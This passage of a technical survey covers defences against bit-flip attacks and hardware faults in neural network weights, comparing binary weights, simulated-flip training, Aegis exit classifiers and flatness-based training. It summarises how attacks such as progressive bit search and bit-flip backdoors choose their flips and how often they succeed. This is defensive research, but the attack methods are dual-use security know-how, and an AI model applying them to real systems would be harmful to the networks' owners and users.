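| ResNet-18 | binary | 93.70% | 157 |

On ResNet-20, clustering doubled the number of flips an attack needed, and binary weights multiplied it by about 4.5. Across the three networks, the gain from binary weights ranged from 1.4 times to 9 times. A defender should probably expect gains of this size and treat the 480-fold figure as an exception. The accuracy loss ranged from almost nothing on ResNet-18 to 2.7 percentage points on the much smaller ResNet-20.

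### Binary signals between the layers

The networks above have binary weights, but their activations, the signals that one layer passes to the next, still take many values. Rakin, Yang and colleagues made both binary in a method that first circulated in 2021. They made the weights of every layer binary, including the first and last, which designers of binary networks often leave at higher precision. The only signals they did not make binary were the input image and those entering the final layer.

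Making both the weights and the signals binary improved robustness much more than binary weights alone. In one test on ResNet-20, the attack needed 28 bit flips against 8-bit weights, 89 against binary weights and 1,080 when the signals were binary as well. But clean accuracy fell from 92.7% with 8-bit weights to 89.01% with binary weights and 82.33% with both binary.

A likely reason for the extra robustness is that binary signals remove small errors. Suppose a layer adds 576 products, each −1 or +1. If the signs are roughly random, the sum is typically about 24 away from zero. Flipping one weight changes the sum by 2, and the next layer receives only the sum's sign, so the flip usually doesn't change what that layer receives. With ordinary signals, the error would carry into the next layer.

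Part of the measured gain could also come from a weakness in the attack rather than the strength of the network. The gradient that guides progressive bit search is only an approximation in a network with sign functions, so the search may rank some damaging bits too low to try them. Rakin, Yang and colleagues used only gradient-guided attacks, so a search designed for binary networks might need fewer than the 1,080 flips they reported.

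### Widening the network

To recover the lost accuracy, *RA-BNN* makes the network wider. In an image classifier, a layer's width is its number of channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. Tripling the width of a fully binary ResNet-20 brings its accuracy close to that of the 8-bit version. However, each channel has weights for every channel in the previous layer, so tripling the width multiplies the number of weights by about nine. Even at one bit each, they would take up more memory than the original 8-bit weights.

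*RA-BNN* therefore adds channels only where they prove useful during training. Each possible channel has an on-off switch controlled by a trainable number. At each step, the program adds random noise to that number, squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and switches the channel on if it reaches 0.5. The squeezed value changes smoothly, so it has a usable gradient, and training can adjust the switches together with the weights. The network starts at its normal width and gains a channel whenever a switch turns on for the first time. Once growth levels off, the program removes the channels whose switches are off and trains the weights again.

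This training also avoids the straight-through gradient by replacing the sign function with a curve that is almost a straight line at first and steepens during training until it is nearly a step. The gradient is therefore accurate early in training, and the network has time to adapt to binary values.

The next table compares 8-bit networks with fully binary ones, before and after widening. Sizes are in megabits. Rakin, Yang and colleagues capped every attack at 5,000 flips.

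| Data and network | Version | Size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-Small | 8-bit | 37.38 | 93.47% | 10.8% (34 flips) |
| | fully binary | 4.66 | 88.75% | 10.99% (1,969 flips) |
| | binary, widened | 26.16 | 91.75% | 80.39% (5,000 flips) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 89.44 | 93.74% | 10.01% (17 flips) |
| | fully binary | 11.18 | 91.10% | 10.98% (666 flips) |
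| | binary, widened | 31.85 | 92.92% | 39.90% (5,000 flips) |
| CIFAR-100 | 8-bit | 90.55 | 75.19% | 1.0% (23 flips) |
| | fully binary | 11.32 | 66.14% | 15.47% (5,000 flips) |
| | binary, widened | 39.53 | 72.29% | 54.22% (5,000 flips) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 93.60 | 69.10% | 0.11% (13 flips) |
| | fully binary | 11.70 | 51.90% | 4.33% (5,000 flips) |
| | binary, widened | 73.09 | 60.90% | 37.10% (5,000 flips) |

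The widened networks still use less memory than the 8-bit ones. The saving is 64% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 56% on CIFAR-100, 30% for VGG-Small and 22% on ImageNet, where the network needed more than six times its original number of weights. Even at that size, it was 8.2 percentage points less accurate than the 8-bit network. On CIFAR-10, the widened networks lost between 0.8 and 1.7 points of accuracy.

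It is less clear whether inference becomes slower. Rakin, Yang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that binary weights and signals cut computation to about a tenth, and they argue that this makes up for the extra channels. That reduction requires hardware built for one-bit arithmetic, and they give no running times for the widened networks.

Widening makes some networks more robust, as the table shows, but it did very little for ResNet-20. The narrow version failed after 1,080 flips and the widened one after 1,150. Widening raised accuracy from 82.33% to 90.18% but made the network seven times as large, though still an eighth smaller than the 8-bit network. Width alone does not protect an 8-bit network much either. Making an 8-bit ResNet-20 four times as wide raised the number of flips needed to break it only from 28 to 36.

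Rakin, Yang and colleagues' method clearly forces an attacker to flip many more bits, but their conclusion that it completely defeats the attack is too strong. They argue that 5,000 flips are out of reach in practice, because flipping 91 bits on a well-protected system took about 95 hours, and at that rate 5,000 would take seven months. But the speed depends heavily on the machine, and in a test on a real computer in *T-BFA*, flipping 11 bits took less than 30 seconds. Two of their own networks also failed in fewer than 5,000 flips, the widened ResNet-20 after 1,150 and the widened ResNet-18 after 4,230 when the attacker tried to send every image to one class.

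### Targeted attacks

He and colleagues designed their defences against an attacker who wants to wreck the network as a whole. An attacker with a narrower aim may need to flip far fewer bits. *T-BFA* tested clustered and binary classifiers on CIFAR-10 against three such aims: making the network assign every image to one class, making it mistake one class for another regardless of side effects, and making it mistake one class for another while still classifying the rest correctly. The table gives the average number of flips.

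| Weights | Clean accuracy | All images to one class | One class to another | Same, other classes kept right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 91.9% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 8-bit, clustered | 91.29% | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| binary | 88.24% | 35.5 | 17 | 16 |

The attack succeeded on more than 97% of the intended images in every case. Clustering made a real difference only for the third aim, which took 2.4 times as many flips. It made almost no difference for the first aim and slightly helped the attacker with the second, although a difference of one or two flips could be chance. Binary weights increased the number of flips needed four to seven times, but never to more than 36.

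These results also show that the number of flips needed depends on the attacker's goal. A targeted attack that sends every image to one class reduces CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10%, just as an untargeted attack does. Against an 8-bit ResNet-20, the targeted attack needed about 4 flips to do this and the untargeted one 28, probably because pushing all answers in one direction is easier than making them wrong in no particular direction. A defender who tests only with an untargeted search can therefore overestimate how many flips a network withstands. But a fully binary VGG-Small needed about twice as many flips for the targeted attack (3,956) as for the untargeted one (1,969).

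In a separate *T-BFA* test with ResNet-20, 2-bit weights were about as hard to attack as binary ones, with the three aims taking 37.6, 17.6 and 19.6 flips. Clean accuracy was 90.3%, two points higher than the binary network's, but 2-bit weights need twice the storage. The comparison is rough because the tests used different classes. With 4-bit weights, the first aim took only 4.4 flips, so most of the benefit appears only below 4 bits.

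The single-image attack in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* needed about 7 flips against an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and it lowered accuracy on other images by 0.09%. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) found that clustering increases the number of flips this kind of attack needs more than doubling the network's width does, but the attack still succeeded every time. Clustering also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.16% to 91.01%, a loss of 1.15 points, compared with 0.6 in the *T-BFA* test and 1.7 in the *RA-BNN* comparison.

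*ZeBRA*, an attack that needs no data from the network's training or test sets, did better than progressive bit search against clustered ResNet-20 networks.

### Fewer places to attack

Binary weights also make a network smaller, which can limit how many bits an attacker can flip. A computer divides its memory into pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and the bits that Rowhammer can flip are often sparse. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) assumes that an attacker can flip at most one bit in each page the network occupies. The study found binary networks an effective defence because they occupy fewer pages. Clustering does not shrink the network, and a clustered ResNet-32 remained vulnerable both to attacks that reduce overall accuracy and to those that cause targeted errors.

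How much protection a limit of one flip per page gives depends on the size of the network. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which fill 66 pages at 8 bits each but only 9 pages at one bit. The limit therefore allows nine flips against the binary version, far fewer than the 89 that progressive bit search needed. A binary ResNet-18 fills about 340 pages, so the limit would not stop an attack that needs 157 flips. Making the signals binary as well raises the number needed to 666, which is above the limit. Widening a network increases the number of pages, but in the *RA-BNN* tests on CIFAR-10 the limit always stayed below the number of flips needed.

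The limit of one flip per page does not always hold, though. In the *T-BFA* attack on a real computer, two of the 11 flipped bits were in the same page. *Don't Knock!* itself warns that binary networks may still be vulnerable to other ways of causing errors, where usable bits are less sparse.

### When the price is worth paying

Neither defence can be quickly added to a finished network, because the weights have to settle into their clusters or signs during training. For a large model, that training alone may rule them out. Clustering adds little work if a designer is training a small image classifier anyway, but it may not stop an attacker, since one who can flip ten chosen bits can usually flip twenty. Researchers were still retesting it against newer defences in 2026. Binary weights make more sense where memory is already scarce, since the designer may want the smaller network anyway,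 and training with simulated bit flips can harden it further. In the networks that Rakin, Yang and colleagues tested both ways, making the signals binary as well required at least three times as many flips as binary weights alone. On a task as hard as ImageNet, however, such networks lose eight points of accuracy even after widening.

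## Retraining with simulated bit flips

Flipping bits during training is a more direct way to make a network robust than clipping or binary weights, which don't expose the network to flips as it learns. Training then favours weights that still work after damage. The stored network stays the same size and runs at the same speed, so only training requires extra computation. The main uncertainty is whether the protection extends to flips unlike the simulated ones.

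### Random bit error training

Stutz and colleagues call their version random bit error training, or RandBET. The designer chooses a bit error rate p. At each training step, the program takes a small batch of images and does the following:

1. It clips the floating-point weights to the chosen limit and quantizes them to integers.
2. It runs the batch through the quantized network and computes the gradient of the loss.
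3. It copies the integers, flips each bit of the copy with probability p, and computes the gradient for the same batch on this damaged copy.
4. It adds the two gradients and uses the sum to update the undamaged floating-point weights.

The program then discards the damaged copy and draws new flips at the next step. For example, suppose a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.69 in the damaged copy. If its gradient is 0.1 in the intact network and 0.3 in the damaged one, and the program subtracts a twentieth of the sum, the weight moves from 0.05 to 0.03. The value 0.69 affects the gradients but never replaces the weight. The other weights also receive gradients from the damaged network, so training adjusts them to compensate for errors elsewhere.

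The gradient from the intact network keeps clean accuracy high and makes training more stable. Flipping bits from the beginning can prevent a network from learning, so on CIFAR-10 the program starts flipping bits only once the loss falls below 1.75. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, so the flips still start early in training. Computing two gradients per step roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

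Without clipping, RandBET lets some weights grow larger, so bit flips change weights by larger amounts. Stutz and colleagues therefore combine RandBET with clipping. The table shows test error on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with no flips or with 1% of bits flipped. The single weight limit is 0.1, and the per-layer limits use w_max = 0.25.

| Network | Flips in training | Error, no flips | Error at 0.5% | Error at 1% | Error at 1.5% |
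|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, single limit | none | 4.82% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| 8-bit, single limit | 1% | 4.90% | 6.36% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
| 8-bit, per-layer limits | none | 4.96% | 6.21% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| 8-bit, per-layer limits | 1% | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |
| 4-bit, single limit | none | 5.29% | 7.71% | 10.62% | 15.79% |
| 4-bit, single limit | 1% | 5.39% | 7.04% | 8.34% | 9.77% |
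| 4-bit, per-layer limits | none | 4.63% | 6.15% | 7.34% | 8.70% |
| 4-bit, per-layer limits | 1% | 4.83% | 5.95% | 6.65% | 7.48% |

RandBET helps in every row, and more so as flips become more frequent, but it helps much less with per-layer limits. At a bit error rate of 1.5%, it lowers the 8-bit network's error by 3.6 percentage points with a single limit and by 1.1 points with per-layer limits. Per-layer clipping alone even beats RandBET with a single limit, so a designer should probably improve the clipping first.

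At very high bit error rates, clipping alone stops working. Stutz and colleagues trained networks with 2-bit weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them with one bit in eight flipped. The networks trained with clipping alone misclassified 90% of the images, which is no better than guessing, compared with 0.9% for those trained with RandBET. RandBET's advantage over clipping is smaller on TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, which suggests that learning with flipped bits becomes more difficult as the task gets harder.

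### Fixed and random error patterns

When a memory chip runs at low voltage, its weakest cells fail, mostly the same ones each time. Engineers can locate these cells and train a network on that exact pattern of errors. This requires expensive equipment, and they have to repeat the process for every chip, memory block and voltage.

Networks trained in this way also perform badly on any other pattern. Stutz and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on one fixed pattern that flipped 2.5% of its bits, and its error on that pattern was 7.87%. They then simulated a higher voltage, at which only 1% of the bits flipped, all of them among the original 2.5%. The error rose to 14.14%. Clipping reduced these errors to 7.41% with 2.5% of bits flipped and 8.50% with 1%. On new random patterns, however, the network with clipping had an error of 12.09% with 1% of bits flipped and 61.59% with 2.5%.

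The network had probably come to depend on the flips. Suppose it needs a weight of 0.05, stored as the integer 5 in a layer with scale 0.01, but that weight's sign bit always flips. Training can settle on −123 instead, which the flip turns into 5. At a higher voltage the cell works correctly, and the computer reads a weight of −1.23. Random patterns rule out this solution because a bit that flips at one training step usually stays intact at the next, so training has to find weights that work with or without any particular flip.

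Networks trained with RandBET also work at bit error rates lower than the one used in training, and the two rates don't have to match exactly. With per-layer limits, an 8-bit network trained with 0.1% of bits flipped had an error of 7.59% when 1.5% of bits were flipped, compared with 8.14% for clipping alone and 7.02% for training at 1%.

Stutz and colleagues also tested RandBET on error patterns measured on two real chips, using a per-layer network trained with 2% random bit flips. On the first chip, where bit errors are close to random, the network's error was 6.14% at a bit error rate of about 0.86% and 7.58% at 2.75%. On the second chip, where bit errors line up along columns and mostly turn 0s into 1s, the network's error was 7.34% at a bit error rate of 1.08%. The protection carried over to real chips, but it took about 2.5 times as many bit errors on the first chip to do about as much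 damage as on the second.

### Flips outside the weights

Bit flips in a low-voltage chip's memory can also damage the input image and the signals passing between layers. Training with flipped weight bits, as RandBET does, barely helps when the inputs are damaged. With 0.5% of the input bits flipped, the error was 22.4% with RandBET and 22.8% with per-layer clipping alone. When Stutz and colleagues also flipped 0.1% of the input bits during training, the error fell to 9.1%, but the error without bit flips rose from 4.62% to 5.50%.

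Flips in the signals between layers are harder to train for, because they occur again after every block of layers. At a signal flip rate of 0.5%, RandBET on the weights alone gave an error of 19.83%, compared with 21.58% for clipping. Adding signal flips to the training reduced this to 12.17% but raised clean error to 7.66%. Training with flips in the weights, inputs and signals gave a clean error of 9.16%, about twice that of a network trained only on weight flips. A designer therefore has to simulate flips everywhere they are likely to occur, but each addition makes the network less accurate when no bits flip.

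### Flip regularization for binary networks

Binary networks suit resistive memory, a low-power type of storage that keeps its contents when switched off. Its lowest-power setting cuts the energy for writing data by a factor of up to 30, but about 3.3% of the bits are wrong. Hirtzlin and colleagues had already used a method called flip regularization to train binary networks for this memory, reversing the signs of random weights at each step. Some of their networks adapted so closely to the flip rate used in training that they became less accurate when fewer bits flipped.

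Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks*, blame the way the program computes the gradient. Let b be a stored weight, and let m be −1 if it flips and +1 otherwise. The network uses m × b. If g is the gradient for the value in use, the chain rule gives m × g for the stored weight, which reverses the direction of the update whenever the weight has flipped. Buschjäger and colleagues instead ignore the flip in this step and apply g to the stored weight.

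Suppose a stored +1 has flipped to −1, and the loss would fall if the value the network used were higher. The chain rule pushes the stored weight down towards −1, so that the same flip would turn it into +1. But if only 5% of weights flip at each step, this weight will be intact in about 19 of the next 20 steps, and a stored −1 would then be wrong. Ignoring the flip when computing the update pushes the stored weight up, which is the right direction for the intact network.

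Averaged over many random flips, the calculus rule still gives the exact gradient of the average loss at the flip rate used in training, which may be why it tunes a network to that rate. Buschjäger and colleagues saw no such tuning in networks trained with their gradient at flip rates from 1% to 20%, but they did not compare the two gradients directly, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. RandBET also applies the damaged copy's gradient directly to the intact weights.

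Training with more flips improves accuracy at high error rates but lowers it at low ones. Networks with convolutional layers, which reuse the same small set of weights at every position in an image, were more fragile than networks without them. Buschjäger and colleagues suggest that this is because one flip in such a layer affects the whole image.

Buschjäger and colleagues also tried to train for robustness without simulating flips. A binary unit whose sum is 24 keeps its sign after any 11 flips, since each changes the sum by only 2. They added a penalty for units whose sums were too close to the point where the sign changes. The penalty moved the sums away from that point, but accuracy fell at every bit error rate, and they concluded the method was unusable in its current form. They suspect it fails because it treats all units alike, although a robust layer can make up for a fragile one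 before it.

### Adversarial bit error training

Since an attacker chooses which bits to flip, a network could be trained against chosen flips, though He and colleagues, who proposed clustered and binary weights as defences, had judged this unpromising. One obstacle is the time needed to find the flips. In tests by Stutz and colleagues, progressive bit search took one to two seconds to choose five flips, so choosing 160 would add at least half a minute to every training step.

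Stutz and colleagues' own attack chooses all the flips together. The designer sets the maximum number, and the attack starts from a random set of flips no larger than that. It then repeats four operations:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss for the damaged network.
2. It moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It quantizes the moved weights and compares them with the original integers.
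4. It keeps the changes only in the weights that moved farthest, up to the maximum number, and restores the rest. In each weight it keeps, it flips only the highest bit that changed.

For example, if the attack has raised a stored 5 (00000101) to 23 (00010111), the bits worth 16 and 2 have changed. It keeps the change to the 16 bit and restores the 2 bit, which leaves 21.

Adversarial bit error training (AdvBET) runs ten rounds of this attack at each training step and uses the resulting damaged network in place of RandBET's randomly damaged copy. Each round needs its own gradient, so a step takes 12 gradient computations, compared with two for RandBET and one for ordinary training. A round reportedly takes 0.15 to 0.2 seconds, so the attack adds 1.5 to 2 seconds to each step, however many bits it flips. The damaged network's loss can be 10 or 100 times that of the intact one, so AdvBET also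 caps the gradients. Even so, small changes in the attack's settings can spoil the training.

The next table gives the highest test error that Stutz and colleagues caused in 80 attempts, using several versions of their attack. All the networks use clipping. During AdvBET training, the attack flipped up to 240 bits on MNIST and up to 160 on the other two datasets.

| Data | Chosen flips | Clipping alone | RandBET | AdvBET |
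|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 0.38% | 0.39% | 0.31% |
| MNIST | 160 | 88.81% | 69.90% | 28.34% |
| MNIST | 240 | 90.11% | 81.16% | 41.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 5.34% | 5.42% | 5.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 160 | 20.48% | 14.66% | 15.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 320 | 60.76% | 33.86% | 26.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 480 | 79.12% | 54.24% | 55.06% |
| TinyImageNet | none | 37.42% | 42.30% | 37.83% |
| TinyImageNet | 160 | 82.94% | 76.74% | 61.06% |
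| TinyImageNet | 240 | 96.37% | 99.94% | 97.73% |

AdvBET is much better than RandBET on MNIST. Training against targeted flips, with a new target class chosen at random each time, lowers the error further, to 31.23% after 240 flips. On CIFAR-10, AdvBET is clearly better only at 320 flips, which hardly justifies computing six times as many gradients. On TinyImageNet, its advantage is that it barely raises clean error. The protection also fails soon after the number of flips exceeds the number used in training. Simulating more flips did not solve this, because the networks then had trouble learning at all.

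RandBET probably does well on CIFAR-10 because it simulates so much damage. At a rate of 2%, it flips about 880,000 bits at each step, including 110,000 top bits, while the attacker in these tests flips a few hundred. Random flips don't target the most damaging bits, but there are enough of them to force the network to spread its computation over many weights.

After 640 flips on CIFAR-10, progressive bit search raised the AdvBET network's error only to 25.91%, while the stronger attack raised it to 77.43%. Testing with progressive bit search alone would therefore have made AdvBET look far better. All the networks in the table use group normalization. With the more common batch normalization, 160 flips chosen by progressive bit search raised a clipped CIFAR-10 network's error to 89.48%, compared with 14.84% with group normalization. Results from these networks may therefore not apply to ordinary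 image classifiers.

### Training on stand-in damage

The simulated damage does not always have to closely match the real fault. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, trained small 8-bit networks for use in places such as spacecraft, where one particle can flip several neighbouring bits. In their tests, a third of the simulated strikes flipped more than one bit. The networks had 18,000 to 70,000 weights and predicted quantities such as house prices or the remaining life of a jet engine.

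Ma and Bloom used cruder damage during training, setting a block of inputs or weights to zero or reversing the signs of a block of weights, and penalized any change in the network's prediction. A separate penalty pulled each row of weights towards a mixture of 32 fixed wave patterns. When the network runs, a weight that doesn't fit its row's pattern is probably damaged, so the program replaces it with a value calculated from the other weights in the row.

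Over six tasks, a network with this combination could tolerate a median of 2.04 times as many flipped bits as an unprotected network before its error rose by 5%. The figure was 1.62 for a SEC-DED code, which stores extra bits so that the computer can correct one flipped bit per block of data and detect two. For a 50% rise in error, the figures were 1.96 for the combination and 1.07 for the code. The code did better when flips were rare, and also at the 5% threshold when only a tenth of strikes flipped more than one bit, so Ma and Bloom's method makes sense mainly where clusters of flips are common.

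With this method, clean error rose by a median of 0.3%, but by 11.8% on one task. Repairing the weights once every 256 runs, and the signals between layers on every run, takes 2 to 2.5 times the arithmetic of an unprotected network of the reference size.

Ma and Bloom then replaced the crude damage with the same kind of bit flips used in their tests. At similar severity, the average result changed by only 3.3%. When the flips were about six times milder, it was 6% worse than with the crude damage. The severity of the simulated damage may therefore matter more than its form. But the comparison is weak evidence about training, because every network also had the wave-pattern penalty and the repairs. Removing the sign reversals from training made almost no difference. The full method reduced the extra error from flips by an average of 13.7% compared with training on crude damage alone, with no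 gain on one of the six tasks.

### Output codes against targeted attacks

In an ordinary classifier, each class has its own output, and training pushes the correct one towards 1 and the others towards 0. An attacker can change the weights behind one or two outputs with little effect on the other classes. In 2022, Özdenizci and Legenstein proposed output code matching, which retrains the network to produce a string of several bits for each class. Suppose the code is 1100 for a hen, 1010 for a goose and 0110 for a duck. To make the network classify hens as geese, an attacker must change the second and third outputs, which ducks also depend on. The attack is therefore more likely to disturb other answers, which makes it easier to notice.

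### Training extra classifiers on a damaged network

Retraining a finished network may be too expensive, or impossible if the owner no longer has the means to train it from scratch. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches small classifiers to the network's internal layers. Each classifier has only two layers and predicts the final answer from the output of the layer it is attached to.

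For every image, the computer picks three to five classifiers at random, counting the network's final layer as one. It runs the network until it reaches a picked classifier whose confidence exceeds a set threshold, then uses that classifier's answer. If none is confident enough, it uses the answer from the last one picked. Most images are classified before they reach the final layer, so an attack that changes only that layer does not affect them. If the random choices are unpredictable, an attacker also cannot know in advance which classifier's answer will be used.

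Flips in an early layer still disturb the signals that reach later classifiers. Wang and colleagues therefore copy the network and damage the copy by repeatedly flipping the bits with the largest gradients. They then train the added classifiers on signals from both the intact and the damaged network.

Wang and colleagues tested three targeted attacks with 50 flips each. Two of them install a backdoor, which makes the network give the answer the attacker chose whenever an image contains a certain pattern. The third is the single-image attack described in the section on clustered and binary weights. The table gives average success rates, calculated from their results, over eight combinations of network and dataset. In the last column, the attacker knows how Aegis works and targets all the classifiers.

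| Attack | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, final layer only (TBT) | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| Backdoor, any layer (ProFlip) | 88% | 22% | 37% |
| Single image (TA-LBF) | 81% | 10% | 31% |

Aegis makes all three attacks much less reliable, but an informed attacker still succeeds about a third of the time. The highest success rate was 60.8%, for the single-image attack on a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10. Binary weights offered no protection against the uninformed version of that attack, which succeeded at least 98% of the time in all eight combinations.

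Most of the protection comes from the random choice of classifiers. Against the ProFlip backdoor attack, random choice alone lowered the average success rate from 88% to 29%, and adding training on the damaged network lowered it to 22%. Against an informed attacker, that training lowered the success rate from 46% to 37%. Without random choice, networks with extra classifiers were often easier to attack than undefended ones, because an attacker can concentrate on the few classifiers that handle most images.

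More flips also weaken the defence. Even an attacker unaware of Aegis, using ProFlip with 500 flips, succeeded 58.3% of the time against a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues consider 500 flips unrealistic because each flip took tens or hundreds of seconds on their test computer. On that computer, an actual Rowhammer attack with ten flips succeeded 77.8% of the time against an undefended network and 2.0% of the time against one protected by Aegis, but this attacker was also unaware of the defence.

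Aegis lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2 percentage points. The added classifiers increased the size of a VGG16 from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes, but more than tripled the size of a ResNet-32, from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes. Training the classifiers was 3 to 8 times faster than training the whole network. Because most images exit the network early, average inference time fell to between 46% and 59% of the original on two small computers, an Nvidia Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi.

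## Reducing the sensitivity of the most fragile weights

Training with simulated bit flips reduces a network's sensitivity indirectly, by letting the weights adjust to the damage. Training can also penalize sensitivity directly, because it is the gradient times the change a flip makes to a weight, and both can be computed. Another option is to penalize the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. Neither penalty makes the stored network larger or slower, but both add training time and sometimes slightly reduce accuracy when no bits are flipped.

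### Flat minima

Training ends near a minimum, a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss. For a small change δ in the weights, the loss is approximately

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column for every weight. The entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which weight i's gradient changes as weight j increases. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the last term remains. If a single weight i moves by a distance Δ, that term is ½ × Hᵢᵢ × Δ², where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss along that weight. At a flat minimum the curvatures are low, so small changes barely raise the loss.

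Suppose a weight has a curvature of 4 and is in a layer with scale 0.01. Rounding it to the nearest integer moves it by at most 0.005, which raises the loss by at most 0.00005. Flipping its sign bit moves it by 1.28, and the same formula gives a rise of about 3.3. The flip moves the weight 256 times as far as the largest rounding error, so its estimated effect is 65,536 times as large. Halving the curvature would still leave an estimated rise of 1.6, which is severe for a ten-class classifier, where random guessing has a loss of about 2.3.

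The estimate is unreliable at that distance because the formula leaves out terms that grow with Δ³ and higher powers. These terms are negligible for rounding errors but may dominate when a weight jumps by more than the largest weight in its layer. The loss can be flat close to the trained weights and steep a little farther away. In floating point, a flip can move a weight to 10³⁵, and the curvature at its original value doesn't predict the loss there. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect flat minima to tolerate rounding, but their tolerance of bit flips can only be determined by experiment.

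### Hessian-aware training

In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) penalize an estimate of the Hessian's trace, which is the sum of the curvatures Hᵢᵢ over all weights. At a minimum of the loss, changing one randomly chosen weight out of N by Δ raises the loss by approximately ½ × Δ² × trace / N on average. Lowering the trace therefore lowers the average damage, as long as the approximation holds.

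The Hessian of a network with 11 million weights has about 120 trillion entries, far too many to compute. Hutchinson's method estimates the trace without computing them all. The program draws a vector v with a random +1 or −1 for each weight and computes vᵀHv. Take two weights with curvatures 3 and 2, and suppose the other two entries of H are both 1. If the entries of v have the same sign, the result is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and if they have opposite signs, it is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. The average is 5, which is the trace. To get Hv, the program takes the dot product of the gradient and v, then differentiates the result again.

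Penalizing all the curvature made training unstable, so Pranto and colleagues try to penalize only the 50 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure the curvature in the most sharply curved directions. In their printed algorithm, however, each of the 50 values comes from a random vector, which rarely lines up with those directions, so the penalty may in practice be closer to one on the ordinary trace. The program applies the penalty only when the estimated curvature exceeds the level seen earlier in training.

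The method lowered the measured trace from 3,809 to 2,730 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Pranto and colleagues tested whether this helps against bit flips by counting the vulnerable weights in 32-bit floating-point networks. They used the definition from *Terminal Brain Damage*, in which a weight is vulnerable if a single flip can cut accuracy by more than a tenth. DeiT-tiny, in the last row of the table, is a small image classifier built as a transformer, the design that language models use.

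| Network and data | Clean accuracy, before and after | Vulnerable weights, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 98.73%, 98.66% | 48.3%, 38.8% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.61%, 98.91% | 46.6%, 34.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.43%, 93.68% | 40.1%, 33.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.13%, 75.09% | 43.4%, 36.6% |
| DeiT-tiny, ImageNet | 72.19%, 71.93% | 43.7%, 36.8% |

At least a third of the weights remained vulnerable in every network, and an attacker needs only one of them. The published version, *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports a 20–50% reduction in bits whose flip destroys at least 90% of accuracy. This helps against random faults by lowering the chance that a flip is catastrophic. Progressive bit search needed more flips to reduce ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%, up from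 13 to 31 on ResNet-18 and from 11 to 29 on ResNet-50.

Flatness probably doesn't explain these gains. In the two digit-recognition networks, more than 90% of the harmful flips hit the top exponent bit, which moves a weight far outside the region where curvature is informative. Pranto and colleagues write that the link between curvature and such large jumps is unclear. They also used different optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates) for the ordinary and Hessian-aware versions of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which may account for some of the difference. The results for rounding weights to 2 bits fit the theory better. Rounding causes a bounded error, and Hessian-aware networks were 1.5% to 14% more accurate than ordinary ones in that test.

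The penalty also acts mostly on the last layers. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the share of vulnerable weights fell by 19 percentage points in the final layer but only by 6.5 points in the convolutional layers, which hold nearly all the weights. In LeNet, the layers closest to the input flattened least. This is a serious weakness because flips in an early layer can do far more damage than flips in a late one, as the attack on VGG16 showed.

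Rahaman and Bhunia retrained an 8-bit ResNet-18 with this method and found no reduction in the share of highly sensitive weights. After retraining, 1.01% of the weights were above the sensitivity threshold that marks the top 1% in the ordinary network. They used ten epochs of further training instead of the original recipe, and ten may have been too few.

When the penalty covers the whole network, Hessian-aware training takes four to six times as long as ordinary training on MNIST and more than nine times as long on CIFAR-10, where an epoch went from 36 to 342 seconds. For ImageNet, Pranto and colleagues started from trained networks and computed the penalty for the last layer only, which made each ResNet-50 epoch about 19% longer. Covering the last four layers more than doubled the time.

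### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) aims for flat minima without second derivatives. It minimizes the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

minimize over w: max L(w + ε), where ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

At each training step, the program moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Each step needs two gradients, as in RandBET, so training takes roughly twice as long.

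The changes that SAM simulates are very different from a bit flip. If a simulated change has length ρ = 0.05 and is spread evenly over 11 million weights, each weight moves by about 0.000015. A sign flip can instead change a single weight by 1.28, which is about 25 times the length of the whole simulated change.

In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) studied chips that store weights as analog quantities, where every weight is slightly off. They compared SAM with training on random noise scaled to the largest weight in each group. SAM produced more accurate networks when the noise was small but did poorly when it was large. Large perturbations moved the weights to places where the gradient was nearly zero and gave little guidance for training. Increasing the perturbation gradually during training reduced the problem.

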